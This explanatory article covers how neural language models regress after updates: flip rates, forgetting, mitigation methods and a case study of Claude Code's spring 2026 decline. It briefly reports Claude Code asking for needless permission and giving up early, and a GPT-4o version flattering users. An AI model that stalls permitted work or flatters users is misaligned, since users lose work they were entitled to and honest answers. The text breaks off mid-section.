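# How neural models fail when they are retrained or fine-tuned repeatedly

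## Updates to a model's weights and changes around them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's output comes close to what its developers want. Chatbots, image classifiers and translation systems all work this way, and their developers usually change them after release. They retrain a model on newer data, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller and narrower set of examples), or alter the weights directly to correct a mistake. Any such change to the weights of a model in use is an update.

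Most updates improve a model in some way, but they can also do damage. A model may lose an ability, give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, become harder to train further, or start behaving in ways nobody intended. People who work on models call a worsening after an update a regression, a term borrowed from software engineering. In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) listed the safe updating of models among the largely open problems of their field and named forgetting as one of the hazards.

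### Weights and gradient descent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, and the result goes to the next layer. The software converts the last layer's output into a probability for every token that could follow, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

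Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one and small when it is near. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Developers repeat the step many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of examples.

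A network with a single weight can show how gradient descent improves the output for one input while making another worse. Suppose the weight w is 2 and the output is w times the input. For the input 3, the network gives 6, but the developer wants 9. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 9 and the gradient is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. A step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weight to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, which reduces the loss to about 6.05. But suppose people also use the network on the input 1, for which the right output is 2. The network gave exactly 2 before the step and gives 2.18 after it. The gradient has no term for this second input because the developer did not include it in the batch.

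A single weight cannot meet two conflicting demands at once, but billions of weights together usually can, provided that the training data contain both. However, each training step adjusts the weights using only the data in that step, even though the model uses the same weights for everything else. A programmer can rewrite the part of an ordinary program that prints invoices without touching the part that calculates tax, but a neural network has no such division, and questions about French grammar and arithmetic pass through the same layers. Some large models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, but each block still handles many sorts of text, and other layers handle all of it. Some weights matter more than others to a given ability, but no developer assigned them to it, and nothing prevents a later gradient step from changing them. Developers would still not want to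 give up shared weights, because training on one kind of text can improve the output on another.

### The kinds of update

Developers have five main ways of changing a model's weights, which differ in how much of the old version they keep.

To retrain a model from scratch, the developer resets its weights to random numbers and trains it on the full dataset, usually with newer material added. Any resemblance between the new version and the old one comes from the data and the training method. For large language models, retraining from scratch is by far the most expensive choice.

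Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Continued pretraining starts from the model's existing weights and trains it further on the same task, using recent text or text from one field, such as medicine.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples that each pair a prompt with the response the model should give. A few thousand examples can be enough to change how a model answers, though they usually cover only a small part of what it can do. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the software adds to them. The model's output depends on the sum, so this also counts as an update.

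Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a desired response. The model produces several answers, and a program or a second model rates them, for example by whether code passes its tests or whether a human reader would prefer the reply. Gradient steps then make the highly rated answers more probable. The developer never specifies which features of an answer led to its score, and training can strengthen any feature that the highly rated answers share.

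A direct weight edit changes one stored fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without a long training run. An engineer finds the weight matrices that matter most for that fact, calculates a small change that makes the model give the new answer, and adds it to those matrices.

A commercial chatbot has normally gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before anyone outside the company uses it. Later versions often add further rounds of training, so one set of weights may result from many updates.

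### Fault, failure and operational profile

To say that an update made a model worse, we need a way to count what goes wrong. Reliability engineers have terms for this, including "fault" and "failure". For example, a cash machine's program might contain a mistaken line that debits the account even if the customer cancels after the machine has counted out the notes. The mistaken line is a fault, which does no harm while customers take their money. A failure is an occasion when a customer cancels at that moment and loses fifty pounds.

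*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause". A fault is dormant until it produces an error, when it becomes active. Standards differ in how they use these terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a later vocabulary in which the error, often a human mistake, comes first and leaves a fault in the software. The relation between fault and failure is roughly the same in both vocabularies.

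How often the cash machine fails depends on its customers as well as its code. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the operational profile as the inputs a program receives together with their relative frequencies. If one customer in a thousand cancels late, the machine fails once in a thousand uses. Move it to an airport, where hurried travellers cancel late once in a hundred, and it fails ten times as often with the same code. In symbols, the probability of failure on the next use is

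p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the frequency of demand x and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a sum of this form for conventional software and argues that the same reasoning carries over to language models, with more difficulty. Since a chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random, F(x) there becomes a probability between 0 and 1. Somebody must also decide what counts as a failure: a refusal may be correct service for one user and a failure for another.

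Counting faults cannot replace this sum, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

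### Three reasons why a deployed model may seem to get worse

The sum also shows that an apparent decline can come from a change in F, meaning that the system now answers the same demands differently, or from a change in P, meaning that people make different demands. In a hosted model, F can change because the weights change or because another part of the service does. Zhao's list of the service's components includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), the decoding settings that govern how the software picks tokens, document retrieval, filters, caching, and the routing of requests to servers.

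When a model gets worse because its weights changed, the decline follows an update. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. Outsiders often cannot tell that an update has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the model's address stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier, from "version drift", in which the model stays the same but its delivery changes. After such a change, nothing in an earlier audit result shows that it is out of date.

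Bugs in the infrastructure that serves a model can by themselves make the model seem damaged. In August and September 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had three such bugs at once. One sent requests to servers meant for a different length of text, and at the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025). Another, a server misconfiguration, corrupted output. The third came from a compiler. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. Some users therefore got much worse responses than others.

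A model's accuracy can change with how it is used, even when nothing is faulty. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends four easier questions for every harder one would see about 84% correct answers, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 62% from identical weights. Using a model in a new place can have a similar effect. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia well on chest X-rays from one hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in which outputs are right for them. Both can affect a frozen model, one whose weights are not being changed.

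Real complaints tend to have a mix of causes. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had got worse. The Codex team found no single large cause (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). More sessions were relying on compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Users had also connected more external tools. Besides these changes in use, the team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and that a decoding bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

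### The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness, meaning ordinary software that sends a Claude model the user's request, a system prompt, the session history and settings, then carries out the edits and commands in the reply. In spring 2026 many users said that it had become worse. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She drew on 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026). Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reported that cases in which it gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission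 rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

In its April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long a model works through a problem before it answers, from high to medium, because high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Musa and Ackerman also count a response that misses its required time as a failure, so by their definition the company was exchanging one kind of failure for another. It restored the higher default on April 7.

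The second change, on March 26, was meant to make idle sessions quicker to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session history, where the model can use it at each new turn. Anthropic intended to delete the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

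On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. Broader tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Going by these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and none was in force between April 10 and April 16. Users still experienced one long decline because each change affected different people at different times. The lower effort setting affected everyone who kept the default, as most did. The deletion bug affected only people who had left a session idle, and it got worse the longer they continued. The length limit came after both fixes, when those users might have expected an improvement. Together,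 the reports looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal complaints. Its own staff were little help because many used different builds of the tool, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion bug in most sessions.

The three causes were a setting, some ordinary code and a few lines of text, all outside the weights, and Anthropic reversed each one without training anything. The test of the length limit comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the investigators removed lines from the prompt while keeping the model the same, and the 3% drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Testing both models helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of the new weights, since users who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 received both changes on the same day. Anthropic had added the limit because Opus 4.7 was wordier than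 its predecessor, so the change in the weights led to the change in the prompt.

The post-mortem doesn't mention weights. It reports that the API, through which other programs reach the models without Claude Code, was unaffected. If the weights had deteriorated, API customers should have noticed too, but only Anthropic's word supports the claim that the API was unaffected. InfoQ and the programmer and commentator Willison (2026) both concluded that the weights were unchanged, and Willison blamed the harness. Some complaints remain unexplained. Laurenzo dated the decline to about February, before the first of the three changes and the same month that Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code. InfoQ also relays a complaint that Claude Code hands parts of a job to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect. If so, some answers would come from a model with different weights, even though nobody had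 updated any.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which supposed regressions of a model often turn out to be changes in the tools or infrastructure around it. Such changes are comparatively easy to fix. Anthropic fixed the last of its three by deleting an instruction. Damage from an update to the weights can't be deleted this way. The developer can restore the old version and lose what the update gained, or train again and risk new damage. The following sections concern changes to the weights and mention changes in software and use only for contrast.

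## Answers that an update turns from right to wrong

An update can make a model more accurate overall but wrong on some questions that the old version answered correctly. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850. The gain of 50 might consist of 90 questions that went from wrong to right (positive flips) and 40 that went from right to wrong (negative flips). The negative flips would then make up about 27% of the new version's 150 errors.

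### Two ways to calculate the rate

In work on image classifiers at Amazon, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They defined it as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases, which gives 4% in the example. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the same definition to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by only the 800 cases that the old version got right, which gives 5%.

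The two results are close here because the old version was good. If it had got only 100 of the 1,000 questions right and the update had broken 40 of those, the rate would be 4% by the older definition and 40% by the newer one. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had earlier proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that stay right. This score is 95% in the original example.

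A very accurate new version can't have many negative flips, since it makes few errors of any kind. Yan and colleagues therefore also compare the flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. In the example, the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%, and the actual rate of 4% is a third of that.

### Why accuracy can rise while answers break

Many settings of a large network's weights give about the same low loss. The random starting weights, the order of the examples and other details determine which one training reaches. Two such settings may make the same number of errors but on different cases. The ordinary loss has no term for the old version's answers, so nothing in training favours the setting that would turn the fewest of them from right to wrong.

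Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-152, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences favor each network, replacing one with the other turns 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without raising accuracy.

Answers can change from right to wrong even between models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Xie and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on seven standard language tasks, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). On average, 4.3% of all cases went from right to wrong between one copy and another. When they moved to a larger BERT on a task about duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of cases went from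 right to wrong, eight times the net gain.

The researchers conjecture that each copy relies on a different selection of patterns in the data. They also generated 500 test cases for each of several narrow skills. On the test of replacing a word with its synonym, the old version made no errors, but larger BERT models trained with five different seeds failed an average of 77% of the cases. Most copies passed or failed nearly all the cases in a given test. A flip rate of a few per cent on a broad benchmark could therefore hide the near-total loss of one small skill.

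### Separating flips from noise

Chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so an answer can change without any update. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two runs with identical weights have a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of giving a right answer followed by a wrong one. Anyone who compares two versions by sampling one answer from each needs to know how often a single version's answers change between runs.

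Retraining with an unchanged recipe provides another baseline. Some answers flip from right to wrong between two such runs, and these flips affect users of the second model, but they result from retraining itself. Only flips beyond that number should be attributed to the new data or method.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 or 8 billion weights. To account for sampling noise, he asked each version every question ten times, and he called a change reliable if it was about twice as large as his estimate of the measurement error. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall, but it got reliably worse on 12.7% of the questions and reliably better on 15.3%. It got worse at law and better at physics, while Llama 3.1 did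 the reverse.

Cacioli's threshold is lenient, because a shift of two right answers in ten could count as reliable, and a model that gets a question right half the time can easily vary that much between runs. Most of Qwen's changes were far larger, with a median of nine answers in ten. He also shuffled the version labels at random and found that chance could produce as many deteriorations as Qwen's 254. But swapping labels turns a deterioration into an improvement of the same size, so this check seems to concern the balance between gains and losses more than whether the changes were noise.

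A common shortcut is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so a rerun should give the same answer. Cacioli found that a quarter of the Llama questions that appeared to change under greedy decoding showed no reliable change over ten samples. Greedy decoding also missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. These shares are rough because the preprint reports 426 changed Llama questions in one place and counts that total 591 in another.

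### Flip rates in five updates of open-weight models

Sheng and Lu made the broadest measurement of real releases, comparing six pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights and were released between July 2023 and April 2025. The tests were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs that must pass automatic tests). Each version gave one greedy answer per question. The table gives the flip rates for five of the pairs, as a percentage of the cases that the old version got right.

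| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3 → 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 → 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. In the other, Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 0.6 points, although Cacioli measured a 1.6-point rise for the same two models on his own selection of MMLU-Pro questions.

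The highest rates can be misleading. Mistral's new version failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had solved, but those 248 are only about 5% of the benchmark's 5,000 problems. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and there is no reason to expect a lucky guess to stay correct after an update. The HumanEval rates are based on 10 to 17 flips each.

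Sheng and Lu did not measure how often answers would change between runs of the same version, or between that version and a retrained copy. Still, Qwen 3's 365 flips on MMLU-Pro are 12.2% of the 3,000 questions, close to the 12.7% that Cacioli found with repeated sampling. The question sets and prompts differed, but the similar rates suggest that sampling noise explains few of the flips. Neither study tested the much larger models that companies sell as their best, and both turned off Qwen 3's option to reason before answering.

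### No single warning sign

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to find a quantity that predicts a flip on a particular question. They scored each candidate by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The simplest predictor tested was the new version's confidence, the probability that it gives to its own answer. Low confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, but scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on the MATH problems. This may be because a long solution can be fluent and probable at every step and still contain a mistake.

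Other candidate signals compared the old and new versions of the model. "Likelihood drift", for example, measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new weights than under the old ones. Adding such a signal to confidence helped in three of the five updates on MATH and helped most often on the programming tests. For Gemma on HumanEval, the best such signal raised the score from 0.42 to about 0.76, but for Mistral on the same test, every such signal tested lowered it. Combining several signals rarely beat the best one, and nothing worked for every task and update.

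Flips were also not limited to questions that were hard for the old version. The old version's low confidence in an answer predicted flips on MMLU-Pro, but was much closer to chance as a predictor on most of the mathematics and programming tests. In the sixth pair, Llama-2 and the much stronger Llama-3, the relation on MMLU-Pro reversed, and the old version's confident answers were more likely to flip.

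These scores depend on knowing which of the old answers were right. In ordinary use nobody knows this, and the new version may be unsure about a question that the old version also got wrong. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Some comparisons between versions held up better, which matters for anyone who wants to send risky requests back to the old version.

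### When people have learned the old version's errors

A new error does more harm if somebody was relying on the old answer. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She still trusts the system on those patients, so she follows its advice when she should check it.

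They tested the idea in an online game. Paid participants decided whether objects were defective, with recommendations from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, but this earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's recommendation also earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

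After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin now made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began making errors on objects where it had been reliable. Until they learned the new pattern, those players did worse than players whose Marvin had not been updated.

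The payments help explain why the harm was so large. A player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update could therefore add at most 15 cents, less than the cost of one wrongly accepted recommendation. With milder penalties, the same update might have helped. But players learned the result after every round, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right and would take longer to notice the change.

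Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining turns right answers wrong. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. For one type of classifier that predicted hospital deaths, the new version was clearly better, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. This is probably close to the worst that happens in practice, because a classifier trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point.

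### Methods for reducing flips, and their costs

Distillation trains a model to match another model's output as well as the right answers. Yan and colleagues adapted it so that the new version imitates the old one mainly where the old one was right:

loss = ordinary loss + Σ (α + β · C(x)) · D(x)

D(x) is the distance between the two versions' outputs on example x, and C(x) is 1 if the old version was right on x and 0 if not. With α = 1 and β = 5, the examples the old version got right count six times as much as the others. On a small image classifier trained twice, this cut the flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% of all cases and raised the new version's error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The developer has to run the old version on the training data, but using the finished model takes no more computation than before.

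Reducing flips adds more errors when the update is large. In another of their experiments, the new version had a bigger network and more training data. Ordinary training brought its error rate down to 23.8%, while training with distillation reached only 28.6% but lowered the flip rate from 3.6% to 2.3%. Distillation therefore made nearly five additional errors per hundred images to avoid about one flip, which is worthwhile only if flips are much worse than other errors.

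An ensemble combines the outputs of separately trained models by averaging or voting. Averaging cancels many peculiarities of single training runs. When Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for the old version and 16 others for the new one, the flip rate was 1.7%, and accuracy was higher too. But every prediction then takes 16 times as much computation, which they consider impractical for large systems.

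Xie and colleagues found a substitute that takes less computation. They fine-tuned 20 copies of BERT and kept the one that turned the fewest answers from right to wrong relative to the other 19. On one small task, this cut the flip rate from 4.3% to 2.8%. The method requires 20 rounds of fine-tuning, which is practical for BERT but hardly so for a large chatbot.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mix the weights themselves. They fine-tune the old version on the old and new data together and then take a weighted average of each weight before and after:

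w_mixed = α · w_old + (1 − α) · w_new

At α = 1 the result is the old version, and at α = 0 it is the new one. Schumann and colleagues report up to three times fewer flips with no loss of accuracy. In all but one of their experiments, some α above zero kept the full accuracy of ordinary retraining. The mixed model is no slower to use. The method requires both versions to have the same architecture, and choosing α requires testing. The evidence comes from a small language model that sorted short texts into categories, with at most 1,500 training examples.

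For larger language models, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter" between the two versions. According to Cacioli, it removed up to 40% of the flips. The method requires extra training, and a new pair of versions would presumably need a new adapter.

Updates that add categories to a classifier cause especially many flips from right to wrong, because the new categories compete with the old ones for the same cases. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and remove it afterwards. To classify old cases correctly despite the bonus, the model has to learn to score the old categories higher by a wider margin, which remains after the bonus is removed. On a large image benchmark, the flip rate fell from 9.2% to about 6%, with almost the same overall accuracy. The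 developer must first train a separate reference model on all the categories, which considerably increases the computation needed for the update.

An operator can also keep the old version running and, for each input, choose between the old and new predictions or merge them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several such methods. They avoid retraining but require running two models. None of the methods in this section eliminates all flips while keeping the full benefit of the update.

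### Flips over a series of updates

A flip rate that is tolerable for a single update may be too high for a model that is updated every month. If each update breaks 5% of the answers that no earlier update has broken, then after ten updates about 60% of the originally correct answers (0.95¹⁰) will have stayed correct throughout.

The 60% figure is a calculation, and nobody has measured it. Sheng and Lu tested two consecutive Qwen updates but reported each separately, without following the same questions through both. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same and that every surviving answer is equally likely to break. If some answers are more fragile than others, early updates break those first and later updates break fewer. Suppose that a fifth of the answers are fragile, that each update breaks a quarter of the fragile ones still intact, and that the rest never break. The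 first update still breaks 5% of all answers, but 81% survive ten updates instead of 60%. On MMLU-Pro, flips were concentrated among answers the old version gave with low confidence, which suggests that some multiple-choice answers are more fragile than others. The results for mathematics and programming give weaker support for this.

The calculation also counts an answer as permanently broken, even if a later update repairs it. In the example at the start of this section, the update broke 5% of the right answers and repaired 45% of the wrong ones. If ten updates in a row did the same, accuracy would climb from 80% to about 90%, but 40% of the questions that the first version got right would have gone wrong at least once. The company's accuracy chart would show only the improvement, even though some users would have lost answers they depended on.

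Finally, a constant 5% depends on each round of training still covering the old tasks. When developers fine-tune a model on new material alone, forgetting can turn far more than 5% of answers from right to wrong in a single update.

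## Capabilities lost through successive fine-tuning

A model forgets when training on later tasks lowers its performance on earlier ones. A law firm might fine-tune a chatbot on contracts and find that it has become worse at arithmetic, although the new examples did not involve arithmetic. Researchers also call this catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in small networks in 1989.

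Every forgotten answer is also a negative flip, but negative flips occur even when developers retrain a model on all its old data. In that case, the model usually gains more correct answers than it loses. Forgetting happens because the new training leaves out the old material, and it can lower the score for a whole subject or skill.

### How learning one task damages another

Let L be the loss on the old task, and let Δ be the change that an update makes to the weights, with one entry for each weight. If the change is small, the old loss changes by about

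L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss, so g·Δ is the sum over all weights of each weight's slope times its change. H is the curvature, a square matrix that gives how quickly each entry of g changes as each weight changes.

A model that has just finished training on the old task is near a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient is almost zero. The damage from an update then depends on the curvature of the old loss, which rises steeply in some directions but is nearly flat in others, where the weights can move a long way without harm. The new task's gradient sets the direction of the update and is not biased towards the flat directions.

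A model with two weights shows both cases. It multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds the results. With w = (1, 1), it correctly gives 2 for the old input (1, 1), so the old loss and its gradient are both zero. With squared error as the loss, every entry of H is 2, and the curvature term is the square of the sum of the two weight changes.

Suppose the developer then trains the model to give 0 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this output, so gradient descent lowers that weight until w = (0, 1). The old input now gives 1 instead of 2. The formula predicts a loss of (−1 + 0)² = 1, which exactly matches the actual loss.

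Suppose instead that the new input is (1, −1) and the output should be 2. Gradient descent raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, until w = (2, 0). The old input still gives 2, and the formula predicts a loss of (1 − 1)² = 0, even though this update moved the weights about 40% further than the harmful one.

The harm in the first case was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) give the right output for both (1, 1) and (1, 0). Gradient descent would have found these weights if the training data had also included the old example. Replay applies this idea by mixing old or generated examples into the new training data.

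### Models with no room left

Replay cannot help if no setting of the weights fits all the data. If the two-weight model must also give 1 for the input (0, 1), no setting of its weights produces all three required outputs. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, looked for the same limit in small language models with 6 million weights. They pretrained one model on about 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000, then trained both on Spanish text. They penalised changes in the models' predictions on text like their original training data to protect what the models had already learned.

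The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, no matter how the researchers set the penalty. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

This may matter for commercial models, because companies often train small models, which are cheap to run, for a very long time to make them good. Marek and colleagues cite up to 60,000 training tokens per weight. But their capacity experiments used far smaller models, and a model with billions of weights may reach its limit differently.

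A low learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed, and below a certain point, lowering it further brought no benefit. A high learning rate during pretraining reduced forgetting too. Earlier work had linked high pretraining rates to flatter minima in the loss, where the entries of H are smaller and the same weight change does less damage.

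### Forgetting in released models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately by comparing almost 30 released models with the versions they came from, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. The table gives the results for some models with 7 or 8 billion weights. "Lost" is the percentage of all questions that went from right to wrong, and "gained" is the percentage that went from wrong to right, both corrected for guessing.

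| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning examples, starting from a pretrained model | R1 Distill Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| A small set of reasoning examples | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
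| A large set of code reasoning examples | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| A large set of mathematics examples | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. After this tuning, Llama lost the ability to answer 10.8% of the questions, although its overall score rose slightly. Large, narrow training sets did the most damage. OpenMath2 lost more than half of the correct answers its starting model had given. OpenThinker3, trained on a large but broader set, lost only 8.4% and gained 9.7%. Bigger models generally lost less. For the s1.1 models, the loss fell from 7.7% with 7 billion weights to 3.9% with 32 billion.

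The losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama lost 25.3% of the questions in the "culture" category and 7.3% of those in mathematics, where it also gained 19.3%. But the culture category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is a poor measure of general cultural knowledge.

The correction for guessing also deserves some caution because Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If accuracy before training is a, the share of questions the model guesses correctly is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the raw count. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses make up 6.7% of the questions, and the correction is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points.

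This correction is probably too small. On the same assumptions, a model with 80% accuracy guesses on 26.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh on a second run, 5% of all questions go from right to wrong without any training, yet the formula subtracts only 1.3 points. Real models repeat many of their guesses, so the true noise should be lower than 5%. Reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, yet it lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. That is a rough minimum for the noise in a strong model, and weaker models probably have more. Losses of 2% or 3% therefore mean little, but noise cannot explain OpenMath2's loss of 28.8%.

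### Damage that accuracy tests miss

A model can keep its knowledge and still become worse to use. When researchers at Thomson Reuters fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion weights on legal material, its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following rose slightly, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *CapTrack* that the definition of forgetting should include any systematic change that harms a model's behaviour, even if its factual accuracy does not fall.

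Researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. The supervised training set had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. They then tested each model on material from 28 benchmarks and reported every score as a percentage change from the original model's score.

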